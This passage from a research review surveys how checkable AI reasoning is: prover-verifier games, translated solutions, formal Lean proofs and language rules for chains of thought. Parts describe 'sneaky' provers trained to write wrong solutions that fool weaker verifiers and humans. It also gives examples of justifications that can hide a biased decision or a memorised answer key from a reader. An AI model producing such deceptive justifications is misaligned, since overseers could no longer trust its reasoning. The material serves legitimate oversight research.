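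Light scrambling did not lower accuracy, although none of the resulting traces passed the check. They failed partly by design, because the models learned to reproduce a scrambled opening that no checker could accept. The scrambled text kept all the original names and numbers, and the sentences after it were intact. A trace can evidently help a model even when a person can't read part of it, but heavier scrambling did lower accuracy, so the content still mattered.

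Even the apparent efficiency of the traces came largely from the training data. Models trained on traces that skipped irrelevant quantities learned to skip them, and those trained on traces that calculated every quantity learned to calculate them all. When the researchers asked the usual models about a different quantity in the same problem, some traces included steps that only the original question needed.

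These models had 124 million parameters and learned from traces written by a program, so the percentages don't carry over to large models or to distillation from a teacher. Some evidence suggests that distilled models do use what they write. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that distilled models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for other models. The text therefore affects the answer, but its steps may still be invalid.

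### Moving a free-form skill into a template

Researchers could test whether distillation recovers accuracy lost to a format by taking a model that solves problems well in free text, rewriting its correct solutions in the required template, and training the model on them. They would then compare its new score with its original score under the same token limit. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test.

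One of Thaker and Bresler's results partly tests whether a skill learned in one reasoning format transfers to another. They took the student trained on free explanations and prompted it with examples to write query plans. Its score fell from 36.9% to 29.2%, so prompting alone did not transfer what it had learned. The student trained on plans from the start scored 45.0% with the same prompt. This shows that a student can learn to work well in a template, but Thaker and Bresler did not then train the free-form student on plans, which would have shown whether further training can transfer an existing skill.

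In *D-CoT*, Ubukata (2026) tested something like the reverse by training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples in which tags marked when to check facts and when to explore other views. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 9.9% and stayed high when it later worked without the tags. If that result holds more widely, developers could train with a template and then drop it. This would save tokens, but readers would lose the labels that made the reasoning easier to navigate.

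## Solutions trained to convince a weaker checker

Developers can let a model choose its own steps instead of following a template, and train it to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. The solutions stayed easy to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) reported avoiding this tax by having one model solve each problem and another rewrite the solution.

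Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error. This is a higher standard than being able to follow the text.

### How the game works

The game has a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover receives a maths problem and is assigned either a helpful role, in which it should write a correct solution, or a sneaky role, in which it should write an incorrect one. In both roles, the solution should convince the verifier, which reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

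The researchers know the right answer to every problem, so a program can label each solution by its final answer. Training then runs in rounds of two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover practises both roles by reinforcement learning, using the new verifier's scores as part of its reward.

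Both models start each round from their original state. Only the verifier's examples change, to include the sneaky solutions that fooled earlier verifiers, so old tricks stop working and the prover has to find new ones.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set up the right multiplication but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the wrong number, so a checker has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

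The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | + score | − score |
| Incorrect, score above average | − score | + score |
| Correct or incorrect, score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover loses 0.3 points for an incorrect solution with a score of 0.3, but a whole point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as slightly less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness ahead of correctness because a reward with the opposite priority worked less well. They suspect that under that reward the two roles quickly developed different styles, and the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

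### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define success by two conditions. In the formulas, the verifier gives a verdict of 1 to accept a solution and 0 to reject it.

> completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verdict on it is 1
>
> soundness: for every problem and every prover of the same family, if the solution is incorrect, the verdict on it is 0

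Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects every solution is sound, and one that accepts every solution gives completeness if the helpful prover is always right.

The researchers prove that an idealised game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions can hold. In that game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then responds as well as it can in each role. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, a freedom no real model has, so the experiments could only test how close training came to the stable outcome.

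One test trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the training steps they needed to fool it. The number generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, none of these provers fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation within the limit of 8,000 steps. Some could still fool verifiers with a thousandth until round 4. Shrinking the verifier to a ten-thousandth made training unstable and the solutions degenerate. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to check.

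The definitions count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could therefore satisfy both conditions by comparing answers and ignoring the steps, however bad the written argument was. A weak verifier is less likely to do this, but it still could on easy problems.

### The tax in 2024, and the people who checked

The model trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that the game preserved half of the gain from training for correctness, which implies that the original model solved about 40%. GPT-4o later solved nearly all such problems, so these figures are out of date.

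The model trained only for correctness began solving each problem in several ways, so its solutions grew longer, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. By the end of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the prover now solved more problems.

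The verifier's preferences therefore carried over to people, at least under time pressure. The 45-second limit penalises long solutions even when they are clear, so readers with more time might have found a smaller difference. The study also excluded about a third of the problems in each round because the prover's sampled solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect.

The evidence that people became worse at catching *sneaky* solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. If the trend is real, the same training that makes correct solutions easier to check also produces a model that is good at writing errors people miss.

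### Why one model may lose accuracy

The prover works out the answer in the same text that the verifier uses to judge it. Trying several methods in that text can help the prover find the answer but make the answer harder for the verifier to judge. Rewarding the prover for convincing a small verifier may therefore discourage the exploration that helps a model solve hard problems.

The reward can also be higher for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing right one, as in the example above. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so learning to write wrong answers may interfere with learning to write right ones. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest the shared model as a possible cause. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed to the 20 points.

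Some evidence suggests that a single model need not lose task performance to make its reasoning checkable. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and maths problem and measured two properties of its reasoning. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

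When the researchers rewarded only right answers, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. When they added a reward for either property, both generally rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. On eight tasks where both had been close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, before the reinforcement learning. With enough explanations, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The explanations probably taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to write down the solutions.

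These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off, but they don't test the conditions of the prover-verifier game. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because it was strong, and they used it to recover answers, not to catch sneaky errors.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two small models the opening part of a larger model's correct reasoning, cut at many lengths, and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for usefulness and was among the four most accurate, at 70%. A capable model can evidently write reasoning that weaker models can use, although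 nobody had trained these models to do so.

### Leaving the rewriting to a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax by training the model to make its working legible. They suggested letting one model solve problems in its own way and training another to turn the first model's working into a clear justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it so that later training could not reduce its accuracy. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier.

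The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer. In the sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right one to avoid. It writes four versions for each solution and role. The researchers rescale the verifier's scores for these four to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled score, v′, determines the reward.

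| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Faithful role, changes the solver's answer | −2 |
| Faithful role, keeps the answer, v′ at or below 0 | −2 |
| Faithful role, keeps the answer, v′ above 0 | (2c − 1) × v′ |
| Sneaky role, gives the right answer | −2 |
| Sneaky role, gives a wrong answer, v′ at or below 0 | −2 |
| Sneaky role, gives a wrong answer, v′ above 0 | v′ |

In the third row, c is 1 if the solver's answer is right and 0 if wrong, so the bracket equals +1 or −1. A faithful translation with a v′ of 1.2 earns 1.2 points if the solver was right and loses 1.2 if wrong. Without the sign change, the faithful translator would learn to make the solver's mistakes as convincing as possible.

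However, the sign change does not reward the translator for exposing a mistake, so the verifier still has to catch the solver's errors. When a solution is wrong, a translation that the verifier finds less convincing than average still loses 2 points. Even the most persuasive translation loses less, because v′ can't exceed about 1.7 among four versions. The translator does best when its translation is barely more convincing than average.

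Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealised version of their game, in which the verifier again commits first. The players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of that translator's translations with correct answers, and the verifier rejects every possible solution with an incorrect answer. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness required the answer always to be correct. Kim and Lee's does not, which makes sense because a solver can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable solutions to others.

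The theorem uses a simpler reward than the experiment, with no sign change, so a more convincing translation gets a higher reward even when the solver is wrong. This is harmless only if nobody can fool the verifier. The theorem also places no requirements on the solver's steps.

### 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B as the solver and translator and Qwen2 1.5B as the verifier. They also trained a single prover in the ordinary way for comparison, and tested everything on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

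| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The solver and the translated version differ by about one problem. If we take the ordinary game's score as the accuracy under the required form, the recovery rate is (56.9 − 22.3) ÷ (57.0 − 22.3), or 99.7%.

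The preserved accuracy is less surprising given that the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time in the test. Accuracy would have been preserved just as well if everything before the answer were nonsense, so the result means little unless the translations were also easier to check.

The evidence on that point is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee also observed that the translations became shorter and better structured. But they did not have people judge the translations, and they do not report whether the verifier caught more errors in the translations than it would have in the solver's own solutions.

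One of their examples is a reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The trained solver worked out that today's number was 126, added 42 and answered 168. The translator's version before training also included the addition. After eight rounds, the faithful translation, condensed here, did not:

```
Yesterday: 42 books
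Today: 3 × 42 = 126 books
Answer: 168
```

The sneaky translation after eight rounds contained the same two steps:

```
Yesterday: 42 books
Today: 3 × 42 = 126 books
Answer: 126
```

A checker can't determine from the steps which answer is right. If anything, 126 follows more naturally from the last line. A verifier that prefers 168 must either add the numbers itself or rely on some other clue, which is the gap in the definition of soundness. The missing addition is easy to supply, but a missing step in a hard problem could make a solution impossible to check. The solver's original solution was the more complete of the two here, which shows that a shorter solution isn't always easier to check, though a single example can't show how often this happened.

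The 22.3% is also a poor basis for estimating how much the ordinary game lowers performance. The gap from the solver is about 35 points, compared with 20 in the OpenAI study, and the two studies used different models, training algorithms and prompts, among other differences. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the right answer, and they stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

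More importantly, the ordinary prover had to write its legible solution straight away, while the other system had up to 2,048 tokens to solve the problem and up to 2,048 more to translate the solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of earlier reasoning could be a main cause of the ordinary prover's loss. A fairer test would let the ordinary prover reason privately and show the verifier only the finished solution. If its accuracy then matched the solver's, the loss would have come from the lack of earlier reasoning, and a separate translator would be unnecessary.

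It is also unclear whether the method works when the models differ greatly in ability. The verifier had roughly a fifth as many parameters as the translator. When Kim and Lee tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, they saw little improvement in legibility. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a recent model. The experiment supports separating the two jobs as a way to protect accuracy, but it does not show that the solutions became easier to check without any loss in performance.

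### What a translated solution is evidence of

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, which is much narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness. Their prompt asks the translator to use the solver's exact reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. A translator could replace a lucky guess with a valid derivation, or one mistake with another that leads to the same wrong answer, and still count as faithful 100% of the time.

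A translation can therefore be a good argument for an answer without recording how the solver reached it, and so can the structured version in two-pass generation. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a model's reasoning from making its solution checkable, and point out that a model can do either without the other.

Some readers need only the argument, because they can check everything the conclusion depends on without trusting whoever wrote it. Someone who needs to know how old Shawna's father is can check two multiplications against the problem, and it doesn't matter whether the solver found 45 by multiplying, guessing or remembering the question. The same is true of a repair schedule that must satisfy a list of constraints, or a formal proof that a program can check line by line.

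This condition is harder to meet outside mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues had small models judge whether the reasoning of larger ones was correct. On maths, the more useful a larger model's reasoning was to weak readers, the more likely it was that solutions the small models flagged as wrong were actually wrong. On graduate-level science questions, no such benefit remained after the researchers accounted for length. They suggest the small models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning. A clear translation can't fix this, because a reader who doesn't know whether a stated fact is true still has to take it on trust.

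The argument is also not enough when the reader wants to learn about the solver. Suppose a model turns down a loan application because of the applicant's name, and a translator then writes a sound case for refusal based on income and debts. A reader could check every figure and agree with the decision without learning about the bias. Or suppose a model scores well on a maths test because it has seen the answer key. Valid derivations written afterwards would make it look better at maths than it is. Similarly, a developer trying to fix a solver's mistakes may not find them in the translation.

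The original trace is better evidence for these purposes, but reading it is not enough either. Puduppully and colleagues, who found correct answers accompanied by invalid steps, stress that their check tests only whether the steps are valid. A model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid, and it may not have reasoned the way a valid trace shows.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can tell which steps of a solution mattered. The researchers had Qwen3 models continue from each step 50 times and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change, but the second time it found a sign error and the chance rose from about 52%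 to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text scored far below the best achievable score. Training them for the task helped considerably when the solution's answer was wrong but only a little when it was right.

A translator that shortens a solution faces the same difficulty, so it could easily drop the step that determined the outcome. A developer who has kept the original can still rerun the solver from any point in it, as Du and colleagues did, but can't do this with the translation alone because the solver didn't write it.

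## Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean or Isabelle. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. A persuasive style, which could win over the weaker models in the prover-verifier games, does not affect the result. The kernel also rejects a proof with a missing step, even if any mathematician would fill it in without thinking, and formal proof is more demanding for a model than any other format in common use.

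### The sum of two even numbers

In ordinary mathematics, it takes two sentences to prove that the sum of two even integers is even:

> If m and n are even, then m = 2a and n = 2b for some integers a and b. So m + n = 2(a + b), which is even.

In Lean, the same theorem and proof might look like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a)
    (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
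    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first four lines are the statement. They declare m and n to be integers and replace the word "even" with its definition: there exists (∃) an integer that gives the number when doubled. The last three lines are the proof. They take a and b from the two assumptions, use a + b as the required c, and call `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, to confirm the equation.

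The choice of number type can change what a statement means. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because subtraction stops at zero. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) lists this rule among the common reasons a model's formal statements are faulty.

A formal statement must also include assumptions that mathematicians leave unsaid. One exam question in *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a proof that a closed convex set in a certain kind of space contains a point closest to any given point. The Lean version adds the assumption that the set is not empty. Without it, the statement would be false, because the empty set is closed and convex but contains no points.

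### Ninety proofs in English, one in Lean

Pu and colleagues collected 100 undergraduate and 100 doctoral-level problems in mathematical analysis, the field that includes calculus. They tested three open models on the same problems in ordinary language and in Lean.

| Problems solved (of 100) | Undergraduate, ordinary language | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, ordinary language | Doctoral, Lean |
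|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

The models had one attempt at each problem in ordinary language and 32 in Lean, so equal conditions would have widened the gap. But GPT-5.5, a language model, graded the ordinary proofs and may have accepted some that were incomplete. The models also tended to work out an informal proof before translating it, and a cap of 32,000 tokens may have cut some translations short. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference of 89 points. GPT-5.5 was the best of the models in Lean, but it proved only 16% of the undergraduate problems and 5% of the doctoral ones in eight attempts.

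Many failed proofs left steps unfinished or cited theorems that do not exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved fewer problems than GLM-5.1 in ordinary language but more in Lean, so success in Lean depends on knowing Lean and Mathlib as well as on mathematical ability.

*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap in applied mathematics. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered between 70.0% and 83.8% of 778 textbook exercises correctly in ordinary language on the first attempt. Each model proved fewer than 20% of them in Lean, even with 32 attempts at each exercise.

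*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the difficulty lies in writing Lean. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. With 128 attempts per problem, it proved 20.0% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones. When the researchers supplied a correct informal proof to translate, both figures stayed the same.

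Asking a model to write its own informal proof first had a larger effect in *MathCoPilot* (2026), raising the share of problems proved by 14 to 19 percentage points for three models. The percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 21 problems, so the gain may be three or four problems. Writing the informal proof first made no difference on integrals or on sequences and series, where no model proved any problems. On one integral, all three models found the right method but left part of the Lean proof blank.

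Some of the gap comes from the stricter standard, not the difficulty of the format. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's o3 gave a correct final answer, its proof was valid only 59.5% of the time. A fair comparison therefore has to grade the whole free-form proof, not just the final answer.

### Split the problem, prove the parts, correct the errors

The usual repair combines informal reasoning with repeated checking. Hilbert, the system built by Varambally and colleagues, uses a general model to reason and a specialised one, the prover, to write Lean:

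1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If the checker accepts one, the work is done.
2. Otherwise, the general model searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes an informal proof, and turns it into a Lean sketch that breaks the theorem into lemmas (smaller results). The checker tests whether the lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem.
3. The prover makes four attempts at each lemma. If all fail, the general model judges whether the lemma is true and well stated. If it isn't, the system goes back and revises the sketch.
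4. If the lemma seems sound, the general model writes a short proof, receives the checker's error messages and corrects it, up to six times per attempt.
5. The system splits any lemma that remains unproved into smaller ones and repeats the process, up to five levels deep.

A sketch for the claim that n² + n is always even might look like this:

```lean
theorem square_plus (n : Int) :
    ∃ c : Int, n * n + n = 2 * c := by
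  have factor : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have product : ∃ c : Int, n * (n + 1) = 2 * c := by sorry
  rw [factor]
  exact product
```

Lean temporarily accepts the gaps marked `sorry`. The last two lines already derive the theorem from the two lemmas, so the system can work on each lemma separately and then fill in the gaps.

On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a difficult North American university competition, the best publicly available prover had solved 13.4%. Hilbert solved 70.0% (462 of 660) with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model. *The Open Proof Corpus* reports that Gemini had written correct informal proofs for almost 83% of a subset of the benchmark. If that figure held for the full set, the recovery rate would be (70.0 − 13.4) ÷ (83 − 13.4), or about 81%. This overstates the recovery, because Gemini wrote its informal proofs without the many rounds of checking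 and correction that Hilbert used. With the weaker gpt-oss-120b as the general model, Hilbert solved only 13.3%, no more than the prover alone.

Kung and colleagues later got good results with LEAP, a system that uses only Gemini 3.1 Pro and no specialised prover. They also measured how much different parts of the repair contribute.

| Method, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Basic problems proved | Advanced problems proved |
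|---|---|---|
| 128 separate attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt, then up to 20 corrections | 36.6% | not reported |
| Splitting into lemmas, without sharing them | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Full system, with shared lemmas | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Revising in response to error messages helped more than starting afresh, and splitting the problem helped most. Plans share lemmas, so a lemma proved for one remains available to all the others. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro, working in ordinary language, had scored 55.2% on the basic problems and 17.6% on the advanced ones. LEAP scored higher, but it used a newer model and far more computation, so its scores don't show that Lean improves reasoning.

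The checker can confirm that a sketch is valid but not that it is useful. On one hard Putnam problem, Gemini proposed a lemma identical to a theorem it was already trying to prove. The checker accepted the sketch, and the system repeated the same circular step until its budget ran out. LEAP therefore has a language model review each plan. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed on that problem in all eight attempts.

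### $74 a proof

When PutnamBench launched in July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, reported that the methods tested had solved one of its 640 Lean problems. By 25 August 2026, the Aleph system had solved all 672 problems in the current version, according to its developer, Logical Intelligence (*Aleph prover*, 2026). The benchmark can therefore no longer show a gap between informal and formal performance, at least for systems with a large enough budget.

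On average, each of Aleph's proofs cost $73.98, took about six hours and required 2,538 calls to the Lean checker. The cheapest cost 9 cents and the most expensive $1,468.74. These costs include failed attempts, except those made before the developers corrected a faulty problem statement.

On high-school competition problems that it had to split into lemmas, Hilbert used an average of 3.6 million tokens and 939 model calls per problem, and it used 22.8 million tokens on the hardest one. LEAP solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in a total of 822 minutes, using about 28 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes another system that solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days.

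Letting a model use the checker and correct its work recovers less of the loss on Long and colleagues' applied problems. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 11.7% to 44.0%, using about 2 million tokens per exercise. On a random sample of 200 exercises, with eight hours for each, the specialised systems M2F and Aristotle solved 71.5% and 62.5%. The best of these scores is at the low end of what general models achieved in ordinary language with a single attempt.

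### Formalising a result after finding it

A model can also find a result informally and formalize it later. In August 2026, Anthropic described a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Claude found the result and, to test it, had other copies of itself review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined the work. Meanwhile, Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, wrote a Lean version, which passed a standard validation tool called comparator.

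The same approach works for proofs written by people. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of the theorem. The proof followed the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in the 1990s.

Formalising a proof after the model has found it loses less than other repairs, because a proof that the checker accepts shows that the theorem is true, regardless of how the model reached it. Readers who want to know how the model found the proof still need the original trace.

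Mistakes in the conversion are also easier to notice in Lean than in JSON or LaTeX, because the checker normally rejects a proof that contains one. JSON and LaTeX have no equivalent check for an answer that went wrong during conversion. A rejected proof may force the developer to spend more money or give up, but the developer won't mistake it for a correct one.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

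The checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Experts had written and cross-checked the Lean statements in PutnamBench, but while working on the benchmark, Aleph identified 28 of them (about 4%) that did not match the English problems. Aleph's developers checked the corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them.

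Models do much worse when they write the statements themselves. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) tested seven models inside real Lean projects. Lean could process 78% of the statements Goedel-Prover wrote, but only 30% had the intended meaning.

People therefore need to check the statement even if they never read the proof. In December 2026, Anthropic released a paper and a Lean proof, both credited to an internal Claude model, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on such a space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no.

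Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) compared the Lean statement with the original problem, definition by definition. It confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. When the auditors removed the condition that the subspace be closed, the proof failed, as it should have, because the claim is false without that condition. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, a separate Lean version of the question, requires the space to have at least two dimensions, since a one-dimensional space has no smaller subspace apart from zero.

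The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean to get a very short, bogus proof accepted. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running a proof through separately written checkers reduces this risk. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof used three such checkers, together with a fixed version of Lean.

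### Thirteen million lines

A proof that a computer can check may be impossible for a person to follow. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, compared with 129 pages for Wiles's original. Aleph's Putnam proofs average 924 lines. The invariant subspace proof is much shorter than the Fermat proof, at 3,753 lines, but the mathematician Cătălin Badea still published a separate explanation for human readers.

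*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how someone can obtain a checked proof without understanding the mathematics well. Traytel, who works on tools for Isabelle, asked Claude to formalise a recent paper in financial mathematics. After three weeks and more than 100,000 lines, he had a finished proof, but by his own account he did not know the field well enough to discuss the mathematics. LEAP keeps an informal explanation beside each formal step, which helps a reader find the idea behind it. The checker does not test those explanations, so they can be wrong even when the proof is right.

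Most work that people give to agents has no equivalent of Lean. Software is a partial exception, and Logical Intelligence built Aleph mainly to prove that code meets a formal specification. Someone still has to write the specification, which is feasible for a sorting program but not for a polite email or a good choice of apartment. A proof could establish that a calendar program never books two meetings in the same room at once, but not that Leo's meeting should last half an hour, because that depends on what the user asked for.

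## Readable chains of thought: language rules and training for monitorability

When no proof checker can verify a model's work, the model's written reasoning is often the best evidence of how it reached a result. Developers can let the model reason without a template and require only that people can read the reasoning. The simplest such rule is that the model reasons in one language the reader knows.

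### A reward for sticking to one language

R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason through reinforcement learning aimed almost entirely at right answers. It often mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. When DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, in 2025, it added a language-consistency reward to the reward for a correct answer:

> language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

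DeepSeek tested the effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. With the reward, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores held steady, and coding scores fell slightly. The loss is small, but the rule covers only language, so a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still skip steps or make no sense.

DeepSeek also changed the style of the reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains of thought in a conversational voice, another model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1 on these examples before reinforcement learning. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek acknowledged that the human-sounding style might lead users to trust the model too much. Some of what makes R1's reasoning pleasant to read therefore comes from this editing and is not evidence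 of how the model solves problems.

### Asked for French, thinking in English

The performance loss is larger when the model has rarely reasoned in the reader's language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open models mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. The models often didn't follow the instruction. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 nearly always reasoned in English when told to use French, and usually in Chinese when told to use Japanese.

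The researchers then forced the language by writing the first sentence of the model's thinking, a statement in the target language that it would think in that language. The table compares the plain instruction with the forced opening for five of the models. The sixth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored below 5% on the competition problems either way.

| Instruction → forced opening (%) | Right language, competition maths | Accuracy, competition maths | Accuracy, graduate science | Accuracy, grade-school maths |
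|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| Distilled R1, 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

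On competition maths, the models lost between 8 and 15 points. The two 32-billion-parameter models lost about a third of their correct answers, and the smaller ones lost about half. Qi and colleagues write that the loss shrinks as models grow, but this is true only of the share of correct answers lost. In points, the larger Skywork model lost slightly more than the smaller one. The scores are averages over 11 languages, including English and Chinese, in which the models reason well, so the typical loss in the other nine is probably larger.

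The researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 worked maths solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. When instructed to, the model then reasoned in Thai or Telugu almost every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell on all the question sets. Using 250 solutions instead of 100 recovered the accuracy only marginally. GPT-4o-mini had translated the solutions from English, and awkward translations may explain some of the loss. A few hundred examples are also very little training compared with what the model had in English.

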